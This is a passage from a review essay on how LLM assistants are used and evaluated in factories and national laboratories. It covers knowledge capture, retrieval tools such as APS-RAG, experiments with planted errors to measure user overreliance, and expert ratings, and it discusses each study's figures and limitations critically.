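The question becomes urgent when experienced people retire. Finkel and Wurster (2026), in *Unlocking Tacit Knowledge in Industrial Production*, cite a forecast that 16.5 million people in Germany will retire by 2036 and 12.5 million will enter the workforce. In May 2025, they held two workshops with 23 managers from 14 German companies, most of them manufacturers, and asked what made it hard to preserve production workers' knowledge and where LLMs might help.

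The managers gave 71 answers about obstacles. Finkel and Wurster classed 30 as social, 27 as technical and 14 as organisational. The social obstacles included poor motivation and fear of becoming replaceable. One manager said, "People keep their knowledge to stay indispensable". Another blamed production pressure, which left nobody time to write things down.

No shop-floor workers attended, so these are managers' theories about workers' motives. In the detergent factories, managers offered similar theories, but operators talked about unreliable software and tools that management had abandoned. A company that listened only to managers might spend on bonuses when it needed a better reporting system.

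The managers rated the usefulness of LLMs for this purpose at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and nobody gave less than 5. These ratings reflect interest rather than experience, since nobody tried a tool at the workshops. The companies also came from the researchers' existing partnerships.

At the end, each manager had two points to give to the uses they considered most valuable. Retrieving information on demand received 18 points and capturing tacit knowledge 17, out of a possible 46. Training new employees received only four, although the managers had mentioned it more often than any other use in their individual answers. Finkel and Wurster nevertheless describe training as a top priority in both the survey and the vote.

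Their proposed tool would reduce the effort of writing. Workers would dictate what they had noticed, an LLM would guide an expert through a structured interview, and software would connect the results to companies' existing spreadsheets. This might suit people close to retirement, who have less reason to fear for their jobs than mid-career colleagues. But somebody would still have to check the transcripts and remove outdated advice. The researchers leave this to future work and have not yet tested the tool.

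Many of the managers' 34 suggestions did not require an LLM, such as pairing experienced workers with new ones, having apprentices document what experts know, and starting a formal handover before someone retires. Only two were about involving workers in the design, which Kernan Freire and colleagues had come to regard as essential.

### A troubleshooting assistant built on a knowledge graph

A company can also start with the documents it already has. Jadhav, Papadakis and Baryannis (2026) did this in *Trustworthy-by-Design Generative AI Assistants for Industrial Troubleshooting* for a manufacturer of made-to-order products whose knowledge is scattered among manuals, old correspondence and experienced staff. The assistant is meant for customers and less experienced employees, who may not recognise a wrong answer.

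An LLM reads the documents and extracts facts, each written as two things and the relation between them, such as "worn seal, causes, low pressure" (a made-up example). Experts do not have to write reports, but they do have to compare each fact with the source and correct or reject it if necessary. The approved facts form a knowledge graph, a network in which the things are nodes and the relations are links.

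The links help retrieve procedures that an ordinary similarity search might miss. A question about low pressure leads to the node for low pressure, then to the worn seal, then to the procedure for replacing it, even if that procedure never mentions pressure. On 20 questions from an expert, similarity search over the graph led to 12 correct answers, and following up to four links led to 17. Following six links led to 16, apparently because it also brought in irrelevant facts. With so few questions, the difference between 16 and 17 is not meaningful, and the advantage over similarity search needs a larger test.

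Experts also rated the assistant's answers to more complex questions, which it produced with the four-link search. Of 71 ratings for correctness, 48 were full marks, 15 were zero and 8 fell in between. The experts marked every incorrect answer as incomplete too. They noted missing items, ambiguous questions that the assistant should have clarified before answering, and cases in which it forgot the earlier conversation. Jadhav and colleagues have yet to study how employees or customers use the assistant, or whether they rely on it appropriately.

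The method can recover what a retired engineer wrote in an old letter, but it needs a lot of expert time. The graph has 1,059 links and covers only part of the company's documentation. If each link took a minute to check, checking them all would take nearly 18 hours, not counting the facts that experts rejected. Jadhav and colleagues call the process labour-intensive and suggest that experts first review facts that affect safety or that the software extracted with low confidence. Experts could then take a long time to notice a mistake that the software made with high confidence.

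## Experiments on industrial tasks: speed, accuracy and the effect of expertise

Workers at the detergent factories could only estimate how much time an assistant might save. Other researchers have measured time, accuracy and mental effort in experiments on industrial tasks. In one experiment, they planted errors in an assistant's answers to see who would follow them. But few participants were factory operators, and few of the tools searched documents.

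### A chatbot against a dashboard

Managers usually look at production data on a dashboard, a screen of charts, tables and filters. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot would serve them better. They recruited 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most were middle managers, and none were shop-floor operators. Software assigned 64 to the chatbot and 70 to the dashboard, keeping the groups similar in self-reported data skills and in familiarity with each kind of tool.

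The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and fetched machine signals, alarms and maintenance records from a database. It did not search manuals or reports. Both groups could use the same year of artificial data, which the researchers modelled on readings from real machines.

Everyone did three tasks in the same order. The first was to find the day in May on which the factory's consumption was highest. In the second, participants chose the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching itself off when idle, and named a runner-up. In the third, they sent a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three different machines, no two of them from the same family. The researchers worked out how complex each task was with a formula that Wood proposed in 1986:

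complexity = pieces of information needed + 2 × links between steps

The first task needed three pieces of information and had no links, so it scored 3. The third needed 19 pieces over five steps with six links, so it scored 31.

After each task, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire about demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. In the table, the chatbot's result comes first in each pair. The workload figures, on a scale from 0 to 100, are calculated from the researchers' subgroup averages.

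| Task | Complexity | Time in seconds | Accuracy | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of highest consumption | 3 | 81 / 118 | 93% / 86% | 14 / 34 |
| Idle cutting machines | 9 | 209 / 181 | 87% / 83% | 23 / 34 |
| Three crews | 31 | 380 / 339 | 47% / 50% | 40 / 51 |

On the easiest task, chatbot users took about a third less time and were somewhat more accurate. They were slower on average on the other two, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all three tasks, neither time nor accuracy differed reliably between the groups.

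Chatbot users found every task less demanding, but the gap in workload shrank by nearly half after the first task. Figliè and colleagues' estimates show that some of this advantage remained on the hardest task, although they write in their discussion that it disappeared as the tasks became harder.

### Why the advantage shrank

For the first task, a chatbot user could type one sentence and read off a date, while a dashboard user had to find the right chart and set the filters. The third task required comparing many figures for many machines. A dashboard keeps several figures in view, but a chat shows them one answer after another, so the user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back. Figliè and colleagues connect this to cognitive fit theory, the idea that people solve a problem better when information is presented in a way that suits the thinking required.

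Practice could also explain the result. The tasks always came in the same order, so dashboard users had already learned their way around the screen by the time they reached the harder ones. The chatbot lost its speed advantage between the first task and the second, but its speed relative to the dashboard got no worse between the second and the third, even though complexity rose far more at that step. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the chatbot's largest relative slowdown should have come on the third task. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of task order.

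Some of the chatbot's speed came from users pasting the task's wording into the chat. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted at least part of a task. On the third task they took 308 seconds on average, compared with 440 for those who never pasted anything and 339 for the dashboard group. A manager with a real problem would rarely have a ready-made description to paste, so the 440-second average may be more realistic. But participants chose whether to paste, and those who did may simply have been quicker workers.

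The accuracy scores for the harder tasks, 47% and 50%, also need careful reading, because they show how far participants agreed with a formula rather than how often they were right. To score the choice of machine for the maintenance crew, the researchers weighted lost availability and downtime at 40% each, alarms at 15% and how heavily the machine was used at 5%. Participants knew which indicators to look at but not these weights, so a manager who cared more about alarms could have made a defensible choice and lost marks.

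The researchers expected people with weak data skills to struggle more with the dashboard. Among participants who rated their own skills lowest, chatbot users scored about 12 percentage points higher for accuracy than dashboard users, and there was no reliable difference among the rest. However, the researchers' planned comparison between the highest and lowest groups was inconclusive. The idea that chatbots mainly help less skilled people is plausible but still needs a proper test.

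Although the chatbot took less effort to use, its users said they were about as willing as dashboard users to act solely on what their tool had told them. Chatbot users were more willing than dashboard users to act after checking with another analytical tool, but not after asking a colleague for a second opinion. These answers are stated intentions, and the questions were written for this study. The results are consistent with the team's smaller trial, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues' *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), in which 20 people, nearly all with a background in computer science, used both tools. In that trial, the chatbot reduced the effort of finding information, while the dashboard remained useful for overview and verification.

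### An assembly assistant that was slower but reduced defects

An earlier experiment used a tool much closer to the ones in the detergent factories. In *Assessment of a large language model based digital intelligent assistant*, Colabianchi, Costantino and Sabetta (2024) built a voice assistant that searched an assembly manual and used GPT-4 Turbo to answer in no more than two sentences. Each chunk of the manual held one complete assembly step, so that a search would not return only part of a step.

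The researchers had trouble recruiting factory workers, so they recruited 30 master's students in management engineering instead. The students assembled a simplified version of a real company's product, a box with dividers, screws, nails and a label. The box's details depended on the country it was for. All the students first practised with the manual. Then 15 used the assistant and 15 kept the manual, and each person assembled two boxes with no time limit.

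Based on the individual times in the paper's appendix, assistant users took 524 seconds on average for both boxes, 36% longer than the 386 seconds manual users took. The delay came mostly from the time the system needed to process speech and produce answers. Without it, the two groups would have been about equally fast, so a quicker system could make assistant users as fast as manual users, but these results don't suggest it would make them faster.

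Yet the assistant users felt less rushed, rating time pressure at 23 out of 100, compared with 47 in the manual group. This is a good reason to distrust studies that ask people whether a tool saved them time. The assistant users' ratings of mental demand fell from 53 after practising with the manual to 32 after using the assistant, while the manual group's fell from 47 to 42. Colabianchi and colleagues warn that the tool's novelty may have made the ratings more favourable.

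The assistant group's boxes also had fewer defects, 11 compared with 19 in the manual group's. The researchers traced five of the 11 to people's own mistakes and six to wrong answers from the assistant, which had answered 93% of 286 questions correctly. One participant asked how many nails to use and where to put them, and the assistant said to put one in each corner, although all four belonged in a single compartment. Each group produced three defects when inserting screws and nails, and all three in the assistant group came from wrong answers.

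So the assistant prevented more defects than it caused, at least among people with no experience of the product. The researchers report no statistical test of the difference, and a few careless people could account for much of it, since one person could produce several defects. They did not test experienced operators, but expect them to recognise a wrong answer from their knowledge of the process.

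### Following planted errors

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, examined what people do when some of an AI assistant's instructions are wrong. The participants were volunteers recruited by e-mail and social media, not operators. They wore an augmented reality headset, which displays text and markers over the wearer's view, and operated a laboratory model of an industrial machine that mixes coloured water, with vessels, pumps and sensors. The assistant's prompt included the instruction manual, so it answered from a document but had no search step that could fail.

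In the first study, 36 people did three mixing tasks. All of them had the manual in the headset, and half also had the assistant, which gave accurate guidance. The assistant did not noticeably reduce workload. On a scale from 1 to 20, workload in the first task averaged 4.5 with the assistant and 4.7 without it, and the averages for the later tasks were just as close. People with the assistant looked at its chat window longer than at the manual (224 seconds compared with 151 in the first task). Those who trusted the assistant more reported less workload, but the study can't show whether trust made the work feel easier or easier work led to trust.

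For the second study, Rejc recruited 18 new people, gave them all the assistant, and introduced plausible errors into three of its 16 instructions for the first task. The participants did not know in advance that some of the guidance was wrong, but they could find the errors by looking carefully at the machine or comparing the assistant's answers with the manual. The manual was correct throughout, and the relevant page appeared next to the chat window.

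Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one of the three wrong instructions they were given. Five followed one, two followed two, and four followed all three. In total, participants followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions, or 39%. The share fell slightly, from 44% for the first planted error to 33% for the last.

| | Followed at least one error (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
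| Trust before the tasks (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Trust after the first task | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Steps done correctly in the first task | 69% | 94% |
| Workload in the first task (1 to 20) | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Time looking at the manual in the first task | 333 s | 289 s |

People who reported more trust after the first task had followed more of the errors. In a simple statistical model, people followed 2.2 times as many wrong instructions for each extra point of trust they reported. People who noticed the errors may have lost trust, while those who missed them saw little reason to. Rejc instead takes the result as support for the view that people who trust an AI system more are more vulnerable to its mistakes. The first explanation is more likely, because the two groups began with nearly the same trust and most of the gap opened during the task. With only 18 people, even the difference in how the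 two groups' trust changed could be due to chance.

The gap in performance is also partly a result of the scoring, since following a wrong instruction counts as a step done wrongly. People in the first group followed an average of 1.9 wrong instructions, which accounts for about 12 of the 25 percentage points. The rest may come from further mistakes caused by those errors, or from less careful work in general. This group also did somewhat worse on the two later tasks, when all the guidance was right.

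Trust did not recover during those later tasks. After the first task, it was 2.6, compared with 3.5 among people in the first study who had received only correct guidance, but nearly half of that difference existed before either group started.

The eye-tracking data do not show that people avoided errors by spending longer with the manual. In the first task, those who followed an error looked at the manual for slightly longer than those who followed none, and Rejc found no link between gaze and the number of errors followed. Over all three tasks, people with higher trust looked more at the chat window and less at the manual, but that analysis appears to count each person three times, which would make the result seem firmer than it is. Someone looking at a page may be comparing it with an answer or just trying to work out what to do next. Rejc even classed people as overrelying if they checked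 the manual and then followed the wrong instruction.

The headset may have made people less sceptical of the instructions it displayed. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants described themselves as generally sceptical of text from LLMs, but they were less sceptical of instructions that augmented reality placed over the objects they were working with. Some said the instructions felt like part of the physical task. Technicians might therefore question an instruction less in a headset than they would if a chatbot on a laptop gave it.

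### Answer style and the user's expertise

If beginners and experts judge answers by different signs, one style of answer may suit only one group. In the MIT master's thesis *A Systems Approach to Redesigning Human-AI Interactions in Gaslift Operations*, Momoh (2025) tested this with a troubleshooting problem from gas lift, in which engineers inject gas into an oil well to help bring the oil to the surface. When production drops, they have to work out the cause.

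The experiment had 131 participants at five levels of expertise. Each saw the same scenario, with answers from one of four LLM "personas" that differed in tone, confidence and accuracy. They rated their trust after each of five steps and explained the rating. Momoh had selected the answers in advance, so participants didn't question a live tool or search documents. They also didn't have to act on a diagnosis.

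Trust differed between the personas and between levels of expertise. The study found no evidence that experts and beginners responded differently to particular personas. That isn't strong evidence that they respond alike, because four personas and five levels of expertise make 20 combinations, with an average of only six or seven people in each. The personas also differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in trust between them came from tone and how much from accuracy.

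Participants' explanations are more informative about expertise. Experts wrote mainly about whether an answer was technically valid, while less experienced people wrote about whether it was clear and gave enough information. A wrong answer can be clear, so a beginner who judges by clarity can easily be misled. This supports the suggestion by Kernan Freire, He and colleagues that novices are worse at spotting hallucinations, although Momoh measured what people valued, not whether they caught errors.

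Clear wording, a cited source and a confidence score were all associated with higher trust, as was accuracy. Momoh recommends that tools show their sources and confidence and adapt their explanations to the user's expertise. But a citation does harm if it makes people trust a wrong answer more and nobody opens the source.

### How much human experts know that models do not

All these experiments tested people who were using a tool. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead gave people and models the same multiple-choice questions about maintaining equipment such as chillers, boilers and air-handling units, which helps to show what an expert could add.

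In many large buildings, engineers write rules that raise an alert when sensor readings meet certain conditions, such as a temperature above 80°F for two hours. A technician then has to decide whether to look for a blocked valve, a slipping belt or something else. The researchers turned 118 such rules, covering 16 types of equipment, into 6,690 questions. Each question describes the equipment and the conditions and asks which action fits, or which one doesn't. The models answered without searching any documents.

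Nine practitioners answered 40 of the questions and got 45% right on average. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On 12 of the 40, none of the practitioners chose the correct answer, but leading LLMs answered 10 of those 12 correctly.

This is weak evidence that models know more than maintenance experts. Nine people can hardly include a specialist in each of 16 types of equipment, and "practitioner" covers people with very different experience. A factory would call the person who has looked after its chillers for ten years, and the average score of a mixed panel is a poor estimate of what that person knows. A comparison with the best person on the panel would also be uncertain, because with only 40 questions, luck alone can move one person's score by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

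The 12 questions that everybody missed are also a biased selection, because they leave out any that people answered correctly and models did not. Nine people guessing at random on 40 four-option questions would all be wrong on only about three. Missing 12 suggests that some wrong options looked better to practitioners than the official answer. That answer is the action listed in the rule, and an experienced technician might have sound reasons to try something else first.

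The models' mistakes are better evidence of when a person is still useful. The best of the 29 LLMs scored 73.6% on the full set, averaged so that common equipment did not dominate. When De Silva and colleagues reversed the conditions in a question, making the original answer wrong, this model still chose it 63% of the time. It had apparently learned which action usually goes with a kind of alert, without working out whether the alert's conditions held. Its score fell by 13.8 points when questions offered up to ten options instead of four. An operator who relied on such a tool would get good suggestions for familiar faults, but might get the same suggestions when the readings contradicted them.

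Removing the short description of the particular machine lowered the accuracy of three models by roughly 9 to 10%. A colleague who works on the line already has that information, which may partly explain why one detergent-factory operator found it easier to ask the expert nearby.

None of these experiments gave a person help from both an AI assistant and a human expert on a problem and compared the results. A Finnish field trial in 2025 came close. Five workers carried out a lifting task with a crane, guided by an assistant built on GPT-4o and by a remote expert who could see what they saw through smart glasses. The assistant had instructions to follow the lifting plan and its safety rules. The researchers then interviewed the workers, but the published summary is about whether an AI system can analyse such interviews as well as trained researchers can. It does not report times or error counts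 for the two kinds of help, or which one the workers preferred.

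## National laboratories: what staff do with a chatbot and how they rate retrieval tools

In January 2024, the IT group at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago, gave all of the laboratory's several thousand employees access to Argo, a chatbot that ran on a private copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Employees could choose what to ask it, whereas researchers decided what people had to find out in the experiments on industrial tasks. Argo was then a general chatbot like ChatGPT and had no document search, so anyone who wanted help with a report had to paste in the text.

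Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025), in *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, studied Argo's first eight months. They counted its users, surveyed 66 employees about LLMs in general, and interviewed 22 of them for half an hour each.

### Who used Argo

Fewer than 10% of the laboratory's employees used Argo in any month. The number of monthly users nearly tripled between February and August, rising by 158% in the science divisions and 200% in operations, which includes finance, IT, safety and building maintenance. Science had 26% more users than operations on average. Wagman and colleagues do not give the number of employees in each group, so these figures don't show which group was more likely to use Argo.

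The counts also leave out other chatbots. Among survey respondents, 82% had tried ChatGPT and 67% had tried Argo. Since so few employees used Argo in a typical month, the survey probably attracted people already interested in LLMs, as the researchers acknowledge. Even in this group, only 29% agreed that LLMs had become essential to their work.

### Text that is easy to check and text that is not

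Staff mostly used LLMs to write emails, reports and code. They usually knew what they wanted to say and needed help with tone or format. One scientist had an LLM write his emails when he was too annoyed to write politely, and a manager used one to make his emails less scientific. Someone writing an email can check a draft in seconds because she knows what it should contain, so in the checking formula c is small and d is close to 1.

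Code is also fairly easy to check because the user can run it, though a program can run without errors and still give wrong results. One safety specialist with no software engineering training used an LLM to build an application for his morning instrument checks and had a working version within a couple of days. He could presumably tell whether a reading looked wrong, but was less able to find a mistake by reading the code.

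Staff hoped for help finding things in large bodies of text. Scientists wanted summaries of the literature, and people in both groups wanted to search the laboratory's rules, from holiday policies to safety standards. Others wanted to ask questions about the transcripts of old meetings. Answers to such requests are much harder to check. A scientist who asks for the main findings of 40 papers doesn't know what the answer should contain, and would have to read the papers to find out what the LLM had missed.

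Nearly 60% of respondents had already used an LLM to summarise literature at least once, about as many as had used one to write code. An operations manager's team used Argo to find themes in 313 responses about a safety incident. So current and hoped-for uses differed partly because of trust, as people had tried summaries but were reluctant to depend on them.

One data scientist kept text files on how he chose the more than 20 parameters his analyses required, and an LLM used the files to help process new data. Whenever he worked on a new dataset, he paid attention to his own reasoning and added it to the files. He benefited from the files himself, unlike the operators in the detergent factories, who wrote fault reports mainly for other people. He thought beginners would benefit even more than he did.

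### Worries about errors and about other people

In written answers to an open survey question about ethical concerns, 44% of respondents raised concerns about reliability and 21% about overreliance. People who did not mention hallucinations may still have worried about them. Respondents complained of wrong information and invented citations. A safety employee said he needed to trace an answer to an authoritative source, which he couldn't do with a chatbot that gave no citations. Scientists thought LLMs were reliable enough for technical information only if the user was an expert who could spot false statements.

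People who felt they understood LLMs worried that others would rely on them too much, but didn't worry about their own reliance. One respondent had seen "very smart researchers" use an LLM to verify information, although the LLM could be wrong too. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such confidence isn't strong evidence that someone can spot errors.

The study cannot show how often staff checked answers. Argo recorded who used it, when, and how long the questions and answers were, but it was designed not to store the text. Several employees said this privacy made them more comfortable using it, but it also meant that nobody could later find out whether an answer was wrong or what the user did with it. Some employees preferred ChatGPT because it offered a better model, and the laboratory's figures did not include that use.

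Wagman and colleagues did not measure time either. NASA has estimated internally that its own chatbot, ChatGSFC, which is open to all its employees, saves more than a hundred work years annually, according to *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026). This is weak evidence that staff work faster, since people can feel less rushed while working more slowly, as in Colabianchi and colleagues' assembly experiment. An estimate based on faster drafting could also miss the time colleagues later spend correcting mistakes.

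### A search tool for an X-ray source

Argo has since grown from a chat window into a service that other programs can use, according to a seminar notice from Argonne National Laboratory (2025). A team at the DSI Clinic, a University of Chicago student programme, worked on connecting it to internal documents. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, used the service to build APS-RAG, a retrieval tool for the Advanced Photon Source, an Argonne particle accelerator that produces X-ray beams for experiments.

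The accelerator's records are spread across nine databases. If the beam is lost, an operator may describe the event in the logbook, while the fault that caused it appears in a maintenance request from days earlier. An internal web page may describe the repair, and the live control system may hold the correct setting. To find out at 3 a.m. how colleagues fixed the same problem before, a technician has to know where to look and how to search each database.

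APS-RAG can search by meaning, by keyword and through a knowledge graph that links faults to components, causes and repairs. Keywords matter because an embedding model may not recognise the exact name of a sensor or magnet. Each search produces a ranked list, and the software combines the lists by giving every record a score:

score = sum of w ÷ (60 + r)

where r is the record's rank in one search and w is the weight of that search. For troubleshooting questions, the weights are 0.3 for meaning, 0.2 for keywords and 0.5 for the graph. A record that comes first in the graph search and 40th by meaning scores 0.5/61 + 0.3/100, or about 0.011. A record that comes first by both meaning and keyword but doesn't appear in the graph results scores only 0.5/61, or about 0.008. The researchers chose the weights from experience with the accelerator.

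Another model then re-ranks the best 50 candidates, and GPT-5.4 writes an answer with links to the original records. In a slower mode, the software also scores the draft and searches again, up to twice, if the score is too low.

### What the 50 questions measured

To test the tool, Sainju and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 50 questions from the accelerator's records, 49 of which had an answer in those records. GPT-5.4 also wrote the reference answers and divided each into three to ten short facts, marking at least two as vital. One question asked which two control settings must be zero to stop a certain scan from hanging. A Claude model then judged which facts appeared in each of the tool's answers. The main measure, strict vital recall, is the share of a question's vital facts that the tool's answer contains, averaged over the questions.

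The researchers compared five versions of the system. All five retrieved records and used the same LLM to write answers, so the study compared search methods rather than work with and without a retrieval tool.

| Version | Vital facts included | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 63.8% | 11.2% |
| Keywords and meaning | 65.5% | 9.4% |
| Keywords and meaning, with repeat searches | 66.1% | 7.9% |
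| Keywords, meaning and graph | 69.1% | 11.3% |
| Keywords, meaning and graph, with repeat searches | 70.3% | 8.7% |

The fullest version scored 6.4 percentage points higher than the simplest, but with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 15.6. None of the differences in recall between versions was statistically significant.

For someone who acts on an answer without checking it, the missing facts matter more than the size of the gain. The best version's answers included 70.3% of the vital facts on average, so they left out about three in ten. If a repair depends on four vital facts, the best version would supply 2.8 of them on average and the simplest 2.6. If every fact had the same independent chance of being included, only 24% of the best version's answers would contain all four, compared with 17% of the simplest version's. In practice,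 the omissions were clustered. Some answers contained every vital fact, while an answer about two months of work on electron-spin simulations had the right outline and dates but only a quarter of the vital facts. More answers are therefore complete than the 24% suggests, but the incomplete ones leave out more, and a reader can't easily tell which is which.

Nearly one in ten of the best version's claims was unsupported, and a technician could find these by opening the cited records. He would still miss many of the omissions, because the answers cited only 57 to 66% of the documents behind the reference answers. If an answer left out the fourth step of a repair, he might have to run another search or ask someone who has done the repair to learn about it.

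About 73% of the documents the tool cited were among those the reference answers relied on. The other 27% may still have been relevant, since each reference answer used only two or three passages and other records may have supported the same point. But some of the links probably took up readers' time without helping them check the answer.

The choice of LLM affected unsupported claims far more than omissions. When the researchers tested ten LLMs with the same search, recall ranged from 58.1% to 70.3%, while the share of unsupported claims ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. Some of the larger open models came close to GPT-5.4 on recall but made about three times as many unsupported claims, so a laboratory that compared models only on recall could easily choose one of them.

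### Why real questions may be harder

APS-RAG would probably do worse on everyday questions than it did in this test. The researchers kept a question only if a search could find the passage it came from, and just one question had no answer in the records, whereas staff also ask about things nobody has written down. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to select the vital facts, and an experienced operator might have chosen others. A Gemini model's judgements largely matched Claude's, but two LLMs can make the same mistakes, and Sainju and colleagues still plan to have human experts check the results.

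The tool's accuracy can also change without the user noticing. In one trial with 19 of the questions, the researchers replaced the re-ranking model with an older method that often failed to produce a usable ranking. The tool still produced answers, but recall fell from 64.5% to 31.8% and unsupported claims rose from 7.7% to 30.0%. In the live system, a software change once switched off the step that expands acronyms, again without any obvious sign. A user who had spent months learning how far to trust the tool would have been judging it by an earlier version.

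Sainju and colleagues did not test whether APS-RAG saves time. In May 2026, it took an average of 89 to 140 seconds to answer each of ten complex questions, depending on which LLM planned the search. That may be much faster than searching nine databases by hand, but it may be slower than asking a nearby operator. Staff asked roughly eight questions a day over two months, and their feedback led to improvements, but the researchers do not report how many answers staff checked or acted on.

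### Asking scientists and equipment users for ratings

Other groups have asked experts to rate a tool's answers. *SpectraQuery* (Vangara, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) presents a GPT-4 assistant for battery research that searches 50 documents and a database of measurements from Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by how they scatter laser light. *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that runs on an open model, using 31 documents chosen by a university astronomy group. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (Kapoor, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave a GPT-4 assistant the manuals for an injection moulding machine and a thermoformer, which heats and shapes plastic sheets.

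| Tool | Raters | Answers rated | Average scores out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpectraQuery | 3 battery scientists | 10 | 4.57 for relevance, 4.17 for accuracy, 3.27 for readability of citations |
| AquiLLM | 5 members of an astronomy group | 141 | 3.80 overall, 4.17 for finding facts, 2.97 for comparisons |
| Equipment Assistant | 3 people experienced with manufacturing equipment | 6 | 4 for two answers, 4.66 for the other four |

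The scores are mostly good, but they can't be used to rank the tools because the questions, raters and scales all differed. The battery scientists were also professional colleagues of the researchers who built SpectraQuery.

The scientists gave SpectraQuery the lowest of its eight scores for readability of citations because they found it hard to trace a reference to a particular source or section. The assistant cites papers by title, so a reader who wants to check a sentence may have to search a whole article. Its database already stores the page number and section heading of each passage, so more precise citations should be possible.

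SpectraQuery can make errors that even a precise citation would not expose. The assistant turns part of each question into a database query, and GPT-5, acting as judge, rated only about 80% of these queries fully correct. Some of the others left out a condition or reversed a "greater than" sign. An answer can therefore match the retrieved data and still be wrong, because the query retrieved the wrong data. GPT-5 rated up to 97% of answers as fully supported by what the assistant had retrieved, but that measure can't detect a faulty query. To find the mistake, a user would have to read the query, which the assistant includes in a downloadable record.

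### Where the average hides the problem

AquiLLM did well when the answer was in one document and poorly when the astronomers asked it to compare models or datasets. Once, it reported a 2.4-fold difference in bias between two prediction models when the sources supported a difference of 1.2. One participant wrote, "when asked to reason across papers it fell apart". The scientists at Argonne had hoped for help with the literature, and some of that work requires this kind of comparison.

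The 141 answers are less evidence than they seem, because they came from only five people, who each asked AquiLLM the same ten questions up to three times. Participants rated only the answers from their own sessions, so when scores for the same question differed, Boscoe and colleagues could not tell whether the answer was worse or the rater was stricter. The participants had also used the tool for about a year, so their ratings may not match those of new users.

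Only three people rated the answers at Oak Ridge, so an average of 4.66 means two fives and a four. The total scores of the higher-rated and lower-rated answers differ by two points, a gap that one rater could have caused. In a larger comparison, experts scored answers to questions drawn from the machine manuals. The assistant averaged 4.58, and GPT-4o, which did not have the manuals, averaged 4.14.

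That average includes a wrong answer about a button labelled "MCF OVERRIDE". The answer described the button as bypassing the limit on the force that closes the mould, but it actually moves a carriage away from the forming station during setup. The expert gave this answer two points out of five, which lowers the average over 100 questions by 0.03 compared with a perfect answer. An operator who pressed the button expecting more force could move the carriage instead. The question came from the manual, so checking the right page would have exposed the error.

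Participants in the smaller study valued being able to go back to the source, and one called an answer a good starting point. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a reason to provide more citations. But people who say they appreciate references may not open them while a machine sits idle.

The Oak Ridge team also built the Composites Guide, which answers questions about composite materials and can supply contact details for researchers and companies. Combining retrieval with human expertise in this way is sensible, because a user who gets a vague answer can call someone. However, most of the researchers listed work at Oak Ridge and may not be the best people to ask. Five researchers compared the guide's answers with GPT-4o's without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the guide for three questions and GPT-4o for the other three, often because of how the answer was organised or how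 much detail it gave. The study did not record whether anyone contacted an expert.

### What ratings leave out

People asked to rate an answer look for faults in it, whereas a technician repairing a broken pump may read the same answer only until she finds something to try. The AquiLLM participants had also agreed on reference answers before giving their ratings, so they could recognise a wrong figure by comparison. Someone using the tool for work usually asks because she doesn't know the answer.

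People may check a highly rated tool less, because they have less reason to check a more accurate one, as in Lijo's model. An average score does not show how serious the remaining errors are.

Ratings don't measure speed because the people giving them don't have to finish a job. The relevant time runs from when a problem arises until someone has solved it, including waiting for the answer, checking it and fixing any mistakes. Suppose a tool finds a procedure in two minutes, checking it takes four, and one answer in ten causes an hour of wasted work despite the check. The average is 12 minutes. If a colleague can explain the procedure in ten minutes, the tool is slower, even if nine out of ten answers would earn full marks. At night, when no colleague is nearby and searching by hand takes 30 minutes, the same tool saves an average of 18 minutes.

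### What a deployment study would have to record

To separate sensible decisions to skip a check from overreliance, researchers studying a tool in daily use would need to keep each question and answer, the retrieved passages and the software version. They would also need to record whether the user opened a source, searched elsewhere or called a colleague, and then whether the user accepted, changed or ignored the answer. Later, an expert who did not know what the user had done would need to judge whether the answer had been right and complete.

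APS-RAG would be a good place to try this, because its citations link to individual records and software could log each click. At eight questions a day, it would produce about 480 answers in two months. If a tenth contained a serious mistake, researchers could estimate roughly how often users notice one, but 48 cases would be too few to compare experts with beginners. Rejc planted errors in a laboratory model, but researchers could not responsibly do the same to speed up this study, because APS-RAG helps run an accelerator.

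Existing workplace studies record only part of how staff use AI tools. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) used search logs from a company's tool for personnel questions and surveyed 25 employees about how often they clicked on the sources below an AI answer. Software could count these clicks more reliably, but watching people work makes it easier to learn why they leave a source unopened.

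To find out whether the tool saves time, researchers would also need a comparison group. They could give the tool to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others and compare how long both groups took to solve similar problems. They would have to include problems for which people never opened the tool, because otherwise they might count only the easy questions that people thought it could answer.

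Such detailed records would take away some of the privacy that made Argo attractive. Operators in the detergent factories worried that managers would use data about their work against them. Laboratory staff who feared that a skipped check would appear in their next appraisal might open every source during the study, and the researchers would learn little about what staff normally do. To ease this fear, an outside research team could hold the logs and give the laboratory only combined results.

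## Sixteen researchers observed: when they check an answer and how

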